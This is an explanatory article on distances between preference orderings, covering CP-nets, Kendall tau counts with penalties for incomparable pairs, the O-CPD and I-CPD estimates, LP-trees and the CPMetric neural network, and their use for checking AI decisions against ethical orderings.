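# Learning distances between people's preferences and values, and using them to limit AI decisions

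## Preferences as orderings, and what a distance between them is

A distance between preferences is a number that measures how much two rankings of the same options differ. Both rankings may come from people, or one may come from a person and the other from a law, a company policy or a moral code. AI researchers took up these distances because software that acts for somebody has to respect both what that person wants and what everybody else will allow.

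*Metric Learning for Value Alignment* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues) gives the example of a driver who wants to go as fast as possible, even if that means running over certain small animals. Society ranks the same actions differently, so a system that drives the car must judge how far apart the two rankings are before it follows the driver's. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) mentions a subtler case, a hiring committee whose ranking of the candidates one would want to compare with laws and guidelines on diversity.

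By their account, the idea of morality as an ordering of actions came from the economist Amartya Sen's *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974). Loreggia, Rossi and Venable describe Sen's proposal more exactly in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (2017). Sen held that morality requires a judgement among preferences, so a moral code ranks whole preference orderings and not only actions. He called this a metaranking. The two versions can be connected by choosing one ordering as the moral one and ranking all others by their distance from it, with nearer orderings ranked higher. The 2017 paper uses distance in this way. This is narrower than a metaranking has to be, because it treats any two orderings at the same distance from the moral one as equally moral, whatever they disagree with it about.

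Representing ethics as another ordering is a modelling choice, justified in large part by convenience. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, argue that ethical principles and preferences both set priorities among possible decisions, so one formalism can represent both and make them comparable. Rossi, in *Moral Preferences*, describes an ethical theory as a function that takes a context and returns an ordering of actions, which may leave some actions unranked.

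Orderings represent some ethical theories badly. Deontological ethics, in the tradition of Kant, sorts actions into the forbidden, the permitted and the obligatory. An ordering can rank killing a pedestrian last, but it doesn't show which actions are unacceptable, and the 2017 paper suggests hard constraints as a better tool for that. Utilitarian ethics also depends on how much worse one outcome is than another, while an ordering records only that hitting an animal is worse than arriving late. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, left open whether a decision system should treat ethical principles like the preferences of an extra, dummy participant or in some quite different way. The work on distances represents preferences and ethical principles in the same formalism but keeps the two orderings separate so that it can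 measure the distance between them.

### Outcomes, orders and CP-nets

An outcome is one complete option, with a value for every feature. If a dinner has two features, main course and wine, then "fish with white wine" is an outcome and "fish" is not. A preference ordering is a set of comparisons between outcomes, written x ≻ y for "x is better than y". In every ordering, if x ≻ y, then y ≻ x is false, and if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z (transitivity). A total order ranks every pair of outcomes, which gives a full ranking from best to worst. A partial order may leave some pairs unranked, and the outcomes in such a pair are called incomparable.

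Someone who is indifferent between two dinners has compared them and judged them equally good, whereas if the dinners are incomparable, the person has no judgment about how they compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three reasons why a comparison may be missing. The person may have a preference that a little reflection would reveal. The comparison may be open to being settled in several ways, with nothing yet to determine which. Or the options may differ in ways that the person cannot weigh against each other, as when someone cannot choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A partial order represents all three cases identically. This matters for a distance because, when one person firmly ranks two options and another person's ordering leaves them unranked, the two people may really disagree,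 or the second may just not have been asked.

Real people also sometimes violate transitivity. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments two at a time, where each box holds a red, a green and a blue ball. The person prefers box 1 to box 2 because of the red balls, box 2 to box 3 because of the green balls, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue balls. These preferences don't form an ordering in the sense used here, so their distance from anyone else's preferences is undefined.

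Asking a person to rank every outcome quickly becomes impractical. With n two-valued features there are 2ⁿ outcomes, so four features give 16 and nine give 512. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, avoids this by recording preferences about one feature at a time, all else equal. Greene and colleagues give the driving example that slow is better than fast on a country road. A CP-net consists of a dependency graph and a table for each feature. In the graph, an arrow from one feature to another means that the preference over the second depends on the value of the first, its "parent". Each feature's table ranks that feature's values once for every combination of its parents' values.

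These tables determine the ordering of whole outcomes. A worsening flip changes only one feature, to a value that its table ranks lower. Outcome x is better than outcome y if a chain of worsening flips leads from x to y. If no chain runs in either direction, x and y are incomparable. If the dependency graph has no directed cycles, the result is a partial order.

This example uses two small CP-nets over the same two features. Feature A is either a (say, fish) or not-a (meat), and feature B is either b (white wine) or not-b (red wine).

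- Net 1: a is better than not-a, and b is better than not-b, always. This diner likes fish and likes white wine, whatever comes with it.
- Net 2: a is better than not-a; given a, b is better than not-b; given not-a, not-b is better than b. This diner also likes fish, but wants white wine with fish and red with meat. (It is the example from Rossi's slides without its third feature, the fruit.)

Four pairs of outcomes differ in a single feature, and the statements settle these directly.

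| Pair of outcomes | Better one in Net 1 | Better one in Net 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b) and (a, not-b) | (a, b) | (a, b) |
| (a, b) and (not-a, b) | (a, b) | (a, b) |
| (a, not-b) and (not-a, not-b) | (a, not-b) | (a, not-b) |
| (not-a, b) and (not-a, not-b) | (not-a, b) | (not-a, not-b) |

In Net 1, (a, b) is at the top. One worsening flip leads from it to (a, not-b) and another to (not-a, b), and a further flip leads from each of those to (not-a, not-b) at the bottom. No chain connects the two middle outcomes, because a chain may contain only worsening flips, and going from fish with red wine to meat with white makes the main course worse but the wine better. So Net 1 ranks five of the six pairs and leaves (a, not-b) and (not-a, b) incomparable.

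In Net 2 the last row of the table points the other way, and the flips now line up in a single chain:

(a, b) ≻ (a, not-b) ≻ (not-a, not-b) ≻ (not-a, b)

That is a full ranking, because the arrow from A to B has left no pair incomparable. Loreggia and colleagues showed more generally in their 2018 paper that each dependency link removes at least one incomparable pair.

Net 2 also shows what CP-nets cannot express. Its order puts fish with red wine above meat with red wine. Many diners who care about the match would reverse those two and rank the four dinners, from best to worst, as fish with white, meat with red, fish with red, meat with white. For them the best main course depends on the wine and the best wine depends on the main course, so the dependency graph has a cycle. Even a CP-net with that cycle would not give the full ranking, because every path from fish with white to meat with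 red passes through a mismatched dinner that is worse than both. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable call this restriction a drawback for ethics in particular, because a CP-net may only approximate the "true" ethical ordering when the formalism rules out some orderings.

Some questions about a CP-net are also much harder to compute than others. In a CP-net without cycles, the best outcome is easy to find by choosing the preferred value for each feature that has no parents and then working down the arrows. Deciding which of two given outcomes is better can be very hard, which the 2017 paper identifies as a concern for an agent that faces two catastrophic options and has little time. Researchers have kept using CP-nets anyway, since they don't require people to give numbers. Loreggia and colleagues cite experiments which suggest that, where information is uncertain, preferences without numbers may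 describe people more accurately. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example of using CP-nets to combine the preferences of several people.

### What makes a number a distance

Loreggia and colleagues compare two CP-nets by the orders they induce rather than statement by statement, because a small change in the statements can make a small or a large change in the order, depending on the feature. Reversing Net 2's line about wine with meat produces the order of Net 1, in which the two meat dinners have changed places and fish with red wine no longer ranks above meat with white. Reversing the single line about the main course moves both fish dinners below both meat dinners. These papers start from the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of outcomes that two orders rank in opposite ways.

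A measure can increase with disagreement without being a distance. A function d that assigns a number to each pair of orderings is a distance, or metric, if it meets four conditions for all orderings P, Q and R.

- d(P, Q) ≥ 0. Full agreement is the floor, and nothing can be closer than that.
- d(P, Q) = 0 exactly when P and Q are the same ordering. Otherwise a reading of zero could hide a disagreement. For CP-nets, "the same" means that both induce the same order.
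- d(P, Q) = d(Q, P). The driver is as far from society as society is from the driver; which side should give way is a separate decision.
- d(P, Q) ≤ d(P, R) + d(R, Q), the triangle inequality. If the driver is close to a neighbour and the neighbour is close to the ethical ordering, the driver cannot be far from it.

If a plausible-looking measure fails one of the conditions, it is usually the fourth. The square of the gap between points on a line is an example. With points at 0, 1 and 2, the neighbouring points are 1 apart, but the outer two are 4 apart, which is more than 1 + 1. With such a measure, knowing that two people are each close to a third gives a much weaker guarantee about how close they are to each other.

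The four conditions rule out some measures but don't determine which of the rest to use. For example, the function that returns 0 for identical orderings and 1 for all others satisfies all four. It is useless in the driver example because it puts someone who drives slightly too fast as far from society as someone who reverses all of society's priorities. A measure that reflects degrees of difference has to come from either writing down a formula and defending it or fitting one to data.

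### Learning the distance, in three senses

Metric learning means learning a distance function directly from samples instead of specifying it in advance. Loreggia and colleagues credit the first formal statement of the problem to Xing, Ng, Jordan and Russell in 2002. Typically, one chooses a family of functions with adjustable numbers, collects examples of which things are near each other, and adjusts the numbers until the function fits the examples as closely as it can.

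As a toy example, suppose two features describe a drive, its speed over the limit in km/h and its delay in minutes. The distance between two drives is w₁ times the difference in speed plus w₂ times the difference in delay, where the weights w₁ and w₂ are unknown. Drive X keeps to the limit and arrives 10 minutes late. Drive Y keeps to the limit and arrives 20 minutes late. Drive Z is 20 km/h over the limit and arrives 10 minutes late. If a person judges X to be closer to Y than to Z, then 10w₂ < 20w₁, so w₂ must be less than twice w₁. This answer rules out some of the possible weights, and further answers can rule out more. Both weights must be above zero, because otherwise two different drives could be at distance zero and the function would not be a metric.

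Loreggia and colleagues describe the training data for metric learning as coming from an oracle, a source that gives the true distance for each pair. This suits their project, where a formula can supply those distances. In general, metric learning can also use comparisons, such as the judgement about X, Y and Z, which only compared two distances. This matters because people can rarely say that two orderings are 0.37 apart, but many could say which of two looks closer to a third.

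The phrase "learned distance" covers three different things in this literature, and they do not ask the same of people.

CPMetric, the neural network of Loreggia and colleagues, learns to imitate a known formula, the Kendall tau distance between two CP-nets. Its advantage is that it runs faster than the formula. The formula supplied every label in the training set and a random generator produced the CP-nets, so the training used no human data. Loreggia and colleagues also generated CP-nets randomly in their 2018 paper, where they give the lack of real-world data as the reason. People are involved only when the network is used, because somebody has to supply the driver's CP-net and the ethical one. A low error means that the network reproduces the formula, but it doesn't show whether the formula matches anybody's sense of what is a serious disagreement.

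Fitting a formula's parameters to human judgements does address that question, as with the weights on speed and delay above. This requires people to judge nearness itself, for example by answering triplet questions (is A closer to B or to C?), sorting pairs into similar and dissimilar, or rating how far apart two options or two rankings are. These judgements take effort to collect and depend on who gives them, so a panel of impatient drivers would have produced different weights.

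The remaining kind starts from choices. Researchers place people and options in one space, where each person has an ideal point, the location they would like best, and prefers options closer to it. The data are ordinary choices between options, such as two films or two policies, so nobody has to judge a distance. The method infers the distances that best explain these choices. It can estimate a distance even between two people who never answered the same question, provided that enough other choices tie their positions to the same space and that people do choose options by how near they are.

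## Counting the disagreements between two people's orderings

The Kendall tau distance dates from 1938, when the statistician Maurice Kendall proposed it for full rankings. CP-nets usually leave some pairs unranked, so Loreggia and colleagues also needed a rule for those pairs. They adapted one that Fagin and colleagues had used in 2006 for rankings with ties. For every pair of outcomes, their distance adds:

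- 0 if both orders rank the pair the same way, or if neither order ranks it;
- 1 if the orders rank the pair in opposite ways;
- p if one order ranks the pair and the other leaves it incomparable, where p is at least 0.5 and less than 1.

Net 1 belongs to the diner who always prefers white wine, and Net 2 to the diner who wants white with fish and red with meat. The nets order four of the six pairs of dinners the same way. They rank the two meat dinners in opposite ways, which adds 1 to the total. Net 2 also ranks fish with red wine above meat with white, while Net 1 leaves those two dinners incomparable, which adds p. With p = 0.5, the total is 1.5.

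A raw count grows with the number of outcomes, so Loreggia and colleagues divide it by the number of pairs that at least one of the nets ranks. Here, at least one net ranks each of the six pairs, so the distance is 1.5/6, or 0.25. A net and its complete reversal are always at distance 1. The formula printed in the group's later papers divides by the number of outcomes instead, which doesn't keep the result between 0 and 1. For example, Net 2 and its reversal disagree on six pairs and have four outcomes, so that formula gives 6/4, or 1.5.

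The lower limit on p comes from the triangle inequality. Suppose Ann prefers x to y, Bob prefers y to x, and Carla hasn't ranked them. Ann and Bob are 1 apart, and Carla is p away from each. If p were 0.4, the distance from Ann to Bob through Carla would be 0.8, which is less than the direct distance. The triangle inequality rules this out, so 2p must be at least 1. Setting p = 1 would count a missing comparison as much as a reversed one. Loreggia and colleagues exclude that value so that each net has exactly one net farthest from it.

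The inequality still holds after dividing the count, even though the divisor changes from one comparison to the next. Carla can enlarge the divisor only by ranking pairs that neither Ann nor Bob ranks. Each such pair adds 1 to the divisor and 2p, which is at least 1, to the count for the detour through Carla. Since no distance exceeds 1, adding at least as much to the count as to the divisor can't make the detour shorter than the direct route.

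### Deriving the penalty from axioms

The choice of p = 0.5 has an older justification. In *Interest-Matching Comparisons using CP-nets*, a master's thesis at North Carolina State University, Wicker (2006) wanted to match social network users by their preferences. He based his distance measure on axioms that Kemeny and Snell had proposed for rankings with ties and that Bogart had generalised to partial orders.

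Three of the seven axioms are the usual conditions for a metric, plus a requirement that the distance between two orders equals the total distance through a third only when the third lies between them. An order lies between two others if it contains every comparison they share and no comparison they both lack. Under the "change of mind" axiom, reversing all of one's preferences covers the same distance as giving them all up and then adopting the opposite ones. Another axiom requires that adding the same new comparisons to two different orders moves each by the same distance. The distance must also stay the same if someone relabels the outcomes, and the smallest positive distance must be 1, which only fixes the unit.

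Bogart proved that exactly one function satisfies all seven axioms. It adds 2 for each inverted pair and 1 for each pair that only one order ranks, so it equals twice the count of Loreggia and colleagues at p = 0.5. The change-of-mind axiom is enough to determine the penalty p. If reversing a comparison counts as 1, then dropping it and adopting its opposite must also total 1, so each step counts as 0.5. Loreggia and colleagues allow a range of values for p but used 0.5 in their experiments.

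The two scales use different divisors. Wicker divides by the largest value that any two orders could reach, so pairs that neither person ranks still count in the divisor. On his scale, the distance between Nets 1 and 2 is 3/12, again 0.25. Net 1 and its reversal are 10/12 apart on his scale but 1 apart on the scale of Loreggia and colleagues, because Net 1 has an incomparable pair. Two people who rank very little and disagree about all of it are therefore far apart on the later scale and close together on Wicker's. The later scale seems better for a safety check, since a shared lack of opinion about most outcomes is poor evidence that two people agree.

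Wicker's thesis also covers two people who care about different features, a case that Loreggia and colleagues left for future work. If one net has no wine feature, he copies its ordering once for each wine and treats dinners with different wines as incomparable. The distance then applies as before.

### What if the missing comparisons were filled in?

The penalty treats every missing comparison as half a disagreement. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* (Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier, 2011) instead considers all the ways of filling the gaps. A total extension of a partial order is a full ranking that keeps all its comparisons and settles the rest. Net 1 has two total extensions. The first puts fish and red wine above meat and white wine, and the second reverses those two dinners. Net 2's ranking disagrees with the first extension about one pair and with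 the second about two.

The nearest-neighbour distance uses the extensions that bring the two orders closest together, so it is 1 here. The Hausdorff distance is 2, because one of the orders here is already total, and in that case it uses the extension of the other order that is furthest away. When both orders are partial, the Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any extension of either order to the closest extension of the other. The penalty count of 1.5 is halfway between the nearest-neighbour and Hausdorff distances.

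The most useful of these numbers depends on why the comparisons are missing. If nobody has asked the driver about some outcomes, the Hausdorff distance from a complete ethical ranking shows how large the disagreement could be once somebody does. The nearest-neighbour distance shows the disagreement if the driver's answers match the ethical ranking as closely as possible. It is also not a metric, because both extensions of Net 1 are at distance 0 from Net 1 even though they differ from each other.

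Brandenburg and colleagues proved that computing the nearest-neighbour distance is NP-complete and computing the Hausdorff distance is coNP-complete, even when one of the two orders is total. No known method computes either distance quickly in every case. Both are easy to compute if the only unranked pairs are ties, so that each ranking is a sequence of groups of equally good options.

The Spearman footrule, another measure of rank disagreement, adds up how many places each option moves between two rankings. Computing it is also NP-complete when one of the orders is partial. *Partial order similarity based on mutual information* (2016) cites a result of Diaconis and Graham that, for full rankings, the footrule is never smaller than Kendall's count and never more than twice as large.

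The penalty count of Loreggia and colleagues doesn't have this difficulty if the two orders are available as lists of comparisons, since a program can go through the pairs. But those lists are hard to produce from CP-nets.

### Estimating the distance from the tables

Nine two-valued features give 130,816 pairs of outcomes. For each pair, a program has to check whether a chain of worsening flips connects the two outcomes. To avoid these checks, Loreggia and colleagues proposed two estimates, O-CPD and I-CPD, that compare only the tables of the two CP-nets.

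O-CPD requires the two nets to be O-legal, which means that the features can be put in a single order O such that every arrow in both nets points forwards. It then turns each net into a full ranking, the way a dictionary sorts words. The first feature in O on which two outcomes differ determines their order, according to the net's table for that feature. O-CPD is the fraction of all outcome pairs on which the two rankings disagree.

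A program can calculate this without writing out either ranking. It first gives each feature the same parents in both nets, copying rows where necessary. For example, Net 1's single statement about wine becomes two rows, "white with fish" and "white with meat". Copying rows doesn't change the ordering. The program then looks for rows that differ between the nets.

The contribution of a differing row follows from counting the pairs that it decides. Suppose there are m features, and the row belongs to a feature X that has k parents and is followed by f features in O. The row decides a pair if X is the first feature on which the two outcomes differ and the parents have the values in that row. The outcomes then share their values on the m − 1 − f features before X. The row fixes k of those values, which leaves 2^(m−1−f−k) possibilities. The f features after X can take any values in either outcome,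 which gives another 2^f × 2^f. Multiplying these together, the row decides

2^(m−1+f−k) pairs.

O-CPD adds up this number for all differing rows and divides the sum by 2^(m−1) × (2^m − 1), the number of pairs among 2^m outcomes. Nets 1 and 2 differ only in the row about wine with meat. Here m = 2, f = 0 and k = 1, so the row decides one pair, and O-CPD is 1/6, while the exact distance is 0.25. The estimate is too low because the dictionary method puts fish with red wine above meat with white in Net 1 too, which removes the penalty for the incomparable pair.

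Where features don't depend on each other, several orders O are possible, and the distance O-CPD gives can depend on which one is used. For example, if Net 3 belongs to a diner who always prefers fish and always prefers red wine, the exact distance between Net 1 and Net 3 is 0.5, but O-CPD gives 1/3 if O starts with the main course and 2/3 if it starts with the wine. Reversing the preference on the first feature in O always produces a distance of more than one half, however many other features there are.

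I-CPD doesn't need a common order. It replaces f with s, the number of features that depend directly on X, so a differing row adds 2^(m−1−k+s). The factor 2^(m−1−k) is the number of pairs that differ only in X and whose order the row determines. The factor 2^s roughly accounts for further pairs that change because chains of flips link them to the first group.

The divisor that Loreggia and colleagues print for I-CPD appears to be wrong, because it has one term per feature while the numerator has one term per differing row. In Net 2, each row about the main course contributes 4 and each row about wine contributes 1, so the printed divisor is 4 + 1 = 5. Completely reversing Net 2 changes one row about the main course and two about wine, so the numerator is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the distance is 6/5. But the paper says that a complete reversal gives a distance of 1. Summing the divisor over rows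 as well makes that distance 1, and changes the distance between Nets 1 and 2 from 1/5 to 1/6.

Even the corrected version isn't a metric, as the three diners show.

| Nets compared | Exact distance | O-CPD, main course first | I-CPD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net 1 and Net 2 | 0.25 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Net 2 and Net 3 | 0.25 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Net 1 and Net 3 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the last column, the distance from Net 1 to Net 3 is 1/3 through Net 2 but 1/2 directly. With the printed divisor, the distance through Net 2 is 2/5, still shorter than the direct one. Loreggia and colleagues state that I-CPD is a metric and omit the proof for lack of space. It fails to be a metric because the amount a row adds depends on which two nets one compares. Nets 1 and 3 have no dependencies, so reversing the wine preference counts for half of the total. When one of the nets is Net 2, the main course has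 a dependent feature and takes up a larger share of the total. O-CPD avoids this problem as long as all the comparisons use the same O.

For screening preferences, losing the guarantee that comes with the triangle inequality matters more than a small average error would.

### How well the estimates did in simulations

Loreggia and colleagues tested the estimates on 1,000 randomly generated CP-nets for each number of features from two to nine. At nine features, computing the exact distance for one pair of nets took about 33 seconds. Either estimate took 27 milliseconds, about 1,200 times faster.

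Each accuracy test took three nets, A, B and C, and checked whether the estimated distances put the same net, B or C, closer to A as the exact distances did. On O-legal nets, O-CPD got about 9% of these comparisons wrong and I-CPD about 13%, and the rates stayed roughly stable as the number of features increased. Guessing would get about half wrong. Two simpler baselines, which turned the tables into vectors and took the cosine or Euclidean distance, did clearly worse than both O-CPD and I-CPD.

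The error sizes are harder to interpret. Loreggia and colleagues report average errors below 10%, and about 7% for I-CPD on nets that are not O-legal, but their formula averages signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. They also write that the approximation is never more than 10% away from the true distance. That can't be true for every pair of nets, since O-CPD is a third too low for Nets 1 and 2.

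The estimates may also have been more accurate on the random nets than they would be on people's actual preferences. O-CPD makes errors only on pairs that at least one of the nets leaves incomparable, and dependencies reduce the number of such pairs. In the simulations a feature could have up to five parents, so in nets of up to six features it could depend on all the others. If people's preferences have fewer dependencies, more pairs will be incomparable. In the extreme case of nine independent features, one outcome is better than another only if it is at least as good on every feature, which holds for 3⁹ − 2⁹ = 19,171 pairs. The other 85% of pairs are incomparable, and the dictionary ranking orders them using an arbitrary order of the features.

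Wicker tried to define a tractable distance between CP-nets twelve years before Loreggia and colleagues, who describe their work as, to the best of their knowledge, the first attempt. His exact distance needed a table with a row and a column for every outcome, which he recognised was impractical, so he proposed another that counted 1 for each added feature, each added arrow and each reversed row. He didn't show that it agreed with the exact distance, and he suspected that important features would need larger weights. Loreggia and colleagues can claim to be the first to give tractable estimates and measure how often they are wrong.

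### Is the exact distance really hard to compute?

The case for using estimates depends on the exact distance being hard to compute, and the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Loreggia and colleagues offer a proof that no fast method can even decide whether the distance between two CP-nets is zero, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof relies on a 2013 result by Santhanam and colleagues that testing whether two CP-nets induce the same order is NP-complete.

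But Loreggia and colleagues assume throughout that the nets have no cycles and no redundant arrows, and for such nets this test looks easy. Every row of a table directly orders some pairs of outcomes that differ in a single feature. If two nets induce the same order, they must agree on those pairs, so their rows must give the same preferences. Since neither net has redundant arrows, their dependency graphs must be the same too. A program can therefore compare the two graphs and then the tables, row by row. Loreggia and colleagues also state in their introduction that the distance is zero only when the nets have the same dependency structure and the same tables. So the proof doesn't seem to apply to the nets for which they define their distance.

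The exact distance could still be hard to compute when it isn't zero. Before the division, the distance between a net and its own reversal equals the number of pairs that the net ranks, so any method for computing the distance can also count those pairs. If the features are independent, a formula gives the count, as in the example with nine features. If they are dependent, nobody seems to have a shortcut. Boutilier and colleagues showed that even deciding whether a chain of flips connects a single pair of outcomes is NP-complete for a large class of acyclic nets, which makes it plausible that the exact distance is hard to compute but doesn't prove it.

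Elsewhere in the 2018 paper, Loreggia and colleagues more accurately call the intractability of the distance a conjecture. In their later work on the neural network CPMetric, they assert that the problem is NP-hard. The result of Brandenburg and colleagues doesn't prove this, because it concerns a different distance and orders whose comparisons are already listed. The simulations do show that the obvious method, going through all pairs of outcomes, becomes slow very quickly.

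### Every disagreement counts the same

Kendall's count also gives every inverted pair the same weight, whether the two people disagree about the colour of a car or about whether it injures someone. This is a more serious objection than the time needed to compute the exact distance.

Suppose a policy for buying cars has two independent preferences, for no injuries over injuries and for blue paint over red. One buyer shares the preference about injuries but prefers red, while another likes blue but prefers cars that injure people. Each buyer reverses the policy's order on two of the six pairs of outcomes. Another two pairs are ranked by either the policy or the buyer, but not both, and these add 0.5 each. Both buyers are therefore at distance 3/6 = 0.5 from the policy, so a system that accepted or rejected buyers by this distance would have to treat them alike.

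This follows from Wicker's axioms, one of which requires every distance to stay the same when the outcomes are relabelled. That is sensible for somebody who knows nothing about the options, but anyone who thinks disagreements about injuries are worse than disagreements about paint has to reject it.

Kendall's count does treat some features as more important than others, but for reasons unrelated to ethics. Wicker compared CP-nets with three features in a chain, where the second depends on the first and the third on the second. With each inverted pair counted as 1, reversing the first feature's table gave a distance of 15 out of 28, reversing the second's gave 9, and reversing the third's gave 5. He took this as a sign that the distance matched intuition, because he interpreted a parent feature as more important to the person than the features that depend on it. But a parent feature can be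 trivial: someone's preferred interior may depend on the paint, while their view about injuries is unconnected to any other feature.

The obvious remedy is to give the pairs different weights. Kumar and Vassilvitskii did something similar for search results in *Generalized Distances between Rankings* (2010). In their version of Kendall's distance, swapping two highly relevant results adds more to the distance than swapping two irrelevant ones, and a swap at the top of the list can add more than a swap at the bottom. Weights for positions make less sense for partial orders, where an outcome may have no definite position, but weights for pairs work without changing the method. The penalties for each pair satisfy the triangle inequality, so their sum with positive weights does too.

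If pairs in the example that differ in injuries count ten times as much as pairs that differ only in paint, the buyer who likes injuries is at distance 30/42, or 0.71, and the buyer who likes red is at 12/42, or 0.29. This is better, but 0.29 is still large for a difference of opinion about paint, and increasing the weight further can't bring that distance below 0.25.

This limit exists because CP-nets don't record which feature matters more. The policy ranks a harmless blue car above a harmful red one, but the CP-net of the buyer who likes red doesn't rank this pair, because the harmless car has the paint he likes less. The distance counts this as half a disagreement about injuries, although the buyer may well consider injuries far more important than paint and couldn't say so in a CP-net.

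### Distances that know which features matter most

Lexicographic preference trees, or LP-trees, record the importance of features as well as their preferred values. To compare two outcomes, one moves down the tree from the most important feature to the first feature on which they differ. The outcome with the preferred value of that feature ranks higher, regardless of the less important features. An LP-tree therefore ranks every pair of outcomes.

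If the policy and both buyers rank injuries as more important than paint, the buyer who likes red disagrees with the policy about two of the six pairs, and the buyer who likes injuries disagrees about four. With the same weights as before, their distances from the policy are 2/42 and 40/42, or about 0.05 and 0.95. The improvement over CP-nets comes from information the buyers had to supply.

LP-trees also have a fast exact method for computing Kendall's distance, which Li and Kazimipour presented in *An Efficient Algorithm To Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees* in the same year as O-CPD. In an LP-tree, exactly one node determines the order of each pair of outcomes. For each pairing of a node from one tree with a node from the other, the algorithm calculates how many pairs of outcomes the two nodes put in opposite orders, then adds up the results.

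Two nodes about the same feature produce disagreements wherever their preferred values conflict. If the nodes are about different features, the disagreements arise because the two people differ on which feature matters more. In Li and Kazimipour's example, one traveller booking a flight cares most about arriving early, and the other cares most about flying at night. They disagree about whether a day flight that arrives early is better than a night flight that arrives late, because each flight gives only one of them what they care about most. This holds whether or not either flight has a stopover, so these two nodes account for 2 × 2 = 4 disagreements. Over all the nodes, the travellers disagree about 20 of the 28 pairs of flights.

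O-CPD is a special case of this calculation. Its dictionary ranking treats O as an order of importance that both people share, even though nobody has said that the features matter in that order. Li and Kazimipour let each person have a different order of importance, which may also change with the values of earlier features, and they allow features with more than two values. Their method is fast when the trees are small, but it loses much of this advantage when every value leads to its own branch, because the tree then has nearly as many nodes as there are outcomes.

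LP-trees rule out trade-offs. A driver who puts safety first in an LP-tree would accept any delay for the smallest reduction in risk. Few drivers have such preferences, so LP-trees would misrepresent most drivers' preferences, though in a different way than CP-nets do.

Some pairs should have no weight because one of the outcomes cannot happen. Constrained CP-nets add rules about which combinations of values are possible. Alkhiri and Mouhoub, in *Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (2022), measure how similar two such nets are when they have the same dependency graph and constraints. They consider only pairs of outcomes that differ in one feature and calculate the share that both nets rank the same way, so a score of 1 means identical preferences.

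Alkhiri and Mouhoub's printed example doesn't fit this definition. In it, two people rank meals made up of a main dish, a side dish and a drink, and they disagree in two of the four rows about the drink. They agree on 10 of the 12 pairs that differ in one feature, so the similarity should be 10/12. Alkhiri and Mouhoub give 2/12, the share of pairs on which the two people disagree.

The formula also counts pairs of meals that the constraints forbid. In one of the paper's examples, the only permitted combination of dishes is beef with salad, which leaves two possible meals, one with red wine and one with white. Two people who disagreed only about which wine to have with beef and salad would disagree completely about the meals they could order, but the formula would still give them a similarity of 11/12.

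## Training a neural network to estimate the distance

Researchers derived the O-CPD and I-CPD formulas by hand. CPMetric, from the same group, is a neural network that estimates the Kendall tau distance from the two CP-nets, without listing either ordering. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program changes little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) introduced the network in *CPDIST* under that name and later renamed it CPMetric.

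### From two CP-nets to one number

A neural network needs numbers as input, so Loreggia and colleagues turn each CP-net into two matrices. The first describes the dependency graph. They start with a grid that has a row and a column for each feature, with a 1 for every arrow and a 0 everywhere else. They then convert this grid into a normalised Laplacian, a standard form in graph analysis. It has 1s on the diagonal and a negative number for each arrow, scaled according to how many arrows touch the two features it connects.

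The second matrix holds the preference tables, with one row for each feature and one column for each combination of all the other features' values. Each cell records which value the person prefers in that case. Here are both matrices for the diner who always prefers white wine (Net 1) and the diner who wants white with fish and red with meat (Net 2). In the preference rows, 1 means the diner prefers fish or white wine.

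| | Net 1 | Net 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Graph matrix, main course row | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Graph matrix, wine row | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Preferred main course (with white, with red) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Preferred wine (with fish, with meat) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The preference matrix alone determines the CP-net. For example, Net 2's last row shows that the wine depends on the main course. The graph matrix therefore adds no information, though it may make the dependencies easier to learn. The preference matrix also loses the compactness that makes CP-nets attractive. With m features, it has m × 2^(m−1) cells. That is 448 cells for seven features and more than ten million for twenty, even if the person's CP-net consists of a few dozen statements.

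An encoder then compresses each CP-net's two matrices into a shorter list of numbers. It has one convolutional network for each matrix, which slides small filters across the matrix to detect local patterns. The encoders for the two CP-nets have the same design, which is why researchers call such a network "Siamese". Bromley and colleagues used a Siamese network in 1993 to verify signatures.

CPMetric joins the two encodings end to end and feeds them into fully connected layers, where every output can depend on every input. Loreggia and colleagues trained one version to output the distance and another to predict which of ten equal intervals between 0 and 1 contains it.

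Loreggia and colleagues also tested whether it helps to train the encoders beforehand. They used autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it, which can learn from CP-nets without knowing any distances. After training these on the CP-nets, they copied the weights of the compressing half into CPMetric. One design used separate autoencoders for the graph and the preferences, and another, the "Siamese autoencoder", combined the two. The reconstruction error for the preferences fell almost to zero within three passes through the data, while the error for the graphs levelled off at about 0.15. The group hoped that encoders trained on small CP-nets could be useful for larger ones, but left this for future work.

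### The training data

For each size from three to seven features, Loreggia and colleagues generated 1,000 CP-nets uniformly at random. They trained the network on pairs formed from 900 of them, tested it on pairs formed from the other 100, and repeated this for ten splits. A program calculated the exact Kendall tau distance for each pair, and the network learned to predict these distances.

No step uses human judgement, so even a perfect CPMetric would only reproduce the formula, which gives disagreements about paint the same weight as disagreements about injuries.

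The network has to generalise, because 900 CP-nets are a tiny sample of the 481,776 possible with four two-valued features or the more than 5.24 × 10⁴⁰ possible with seven. Three features are an exception, because only 488 such CP-nets exist, so the 1,000 random ones must include repeats. The training set for three features has about 17,000 samples.

For the larger sizes, Loreggia and colleagues report 800,000 training samples, but 900 CP-nets form only 404,550 pairs. They may have included each pair in both orders, which would give 809,100 samples.

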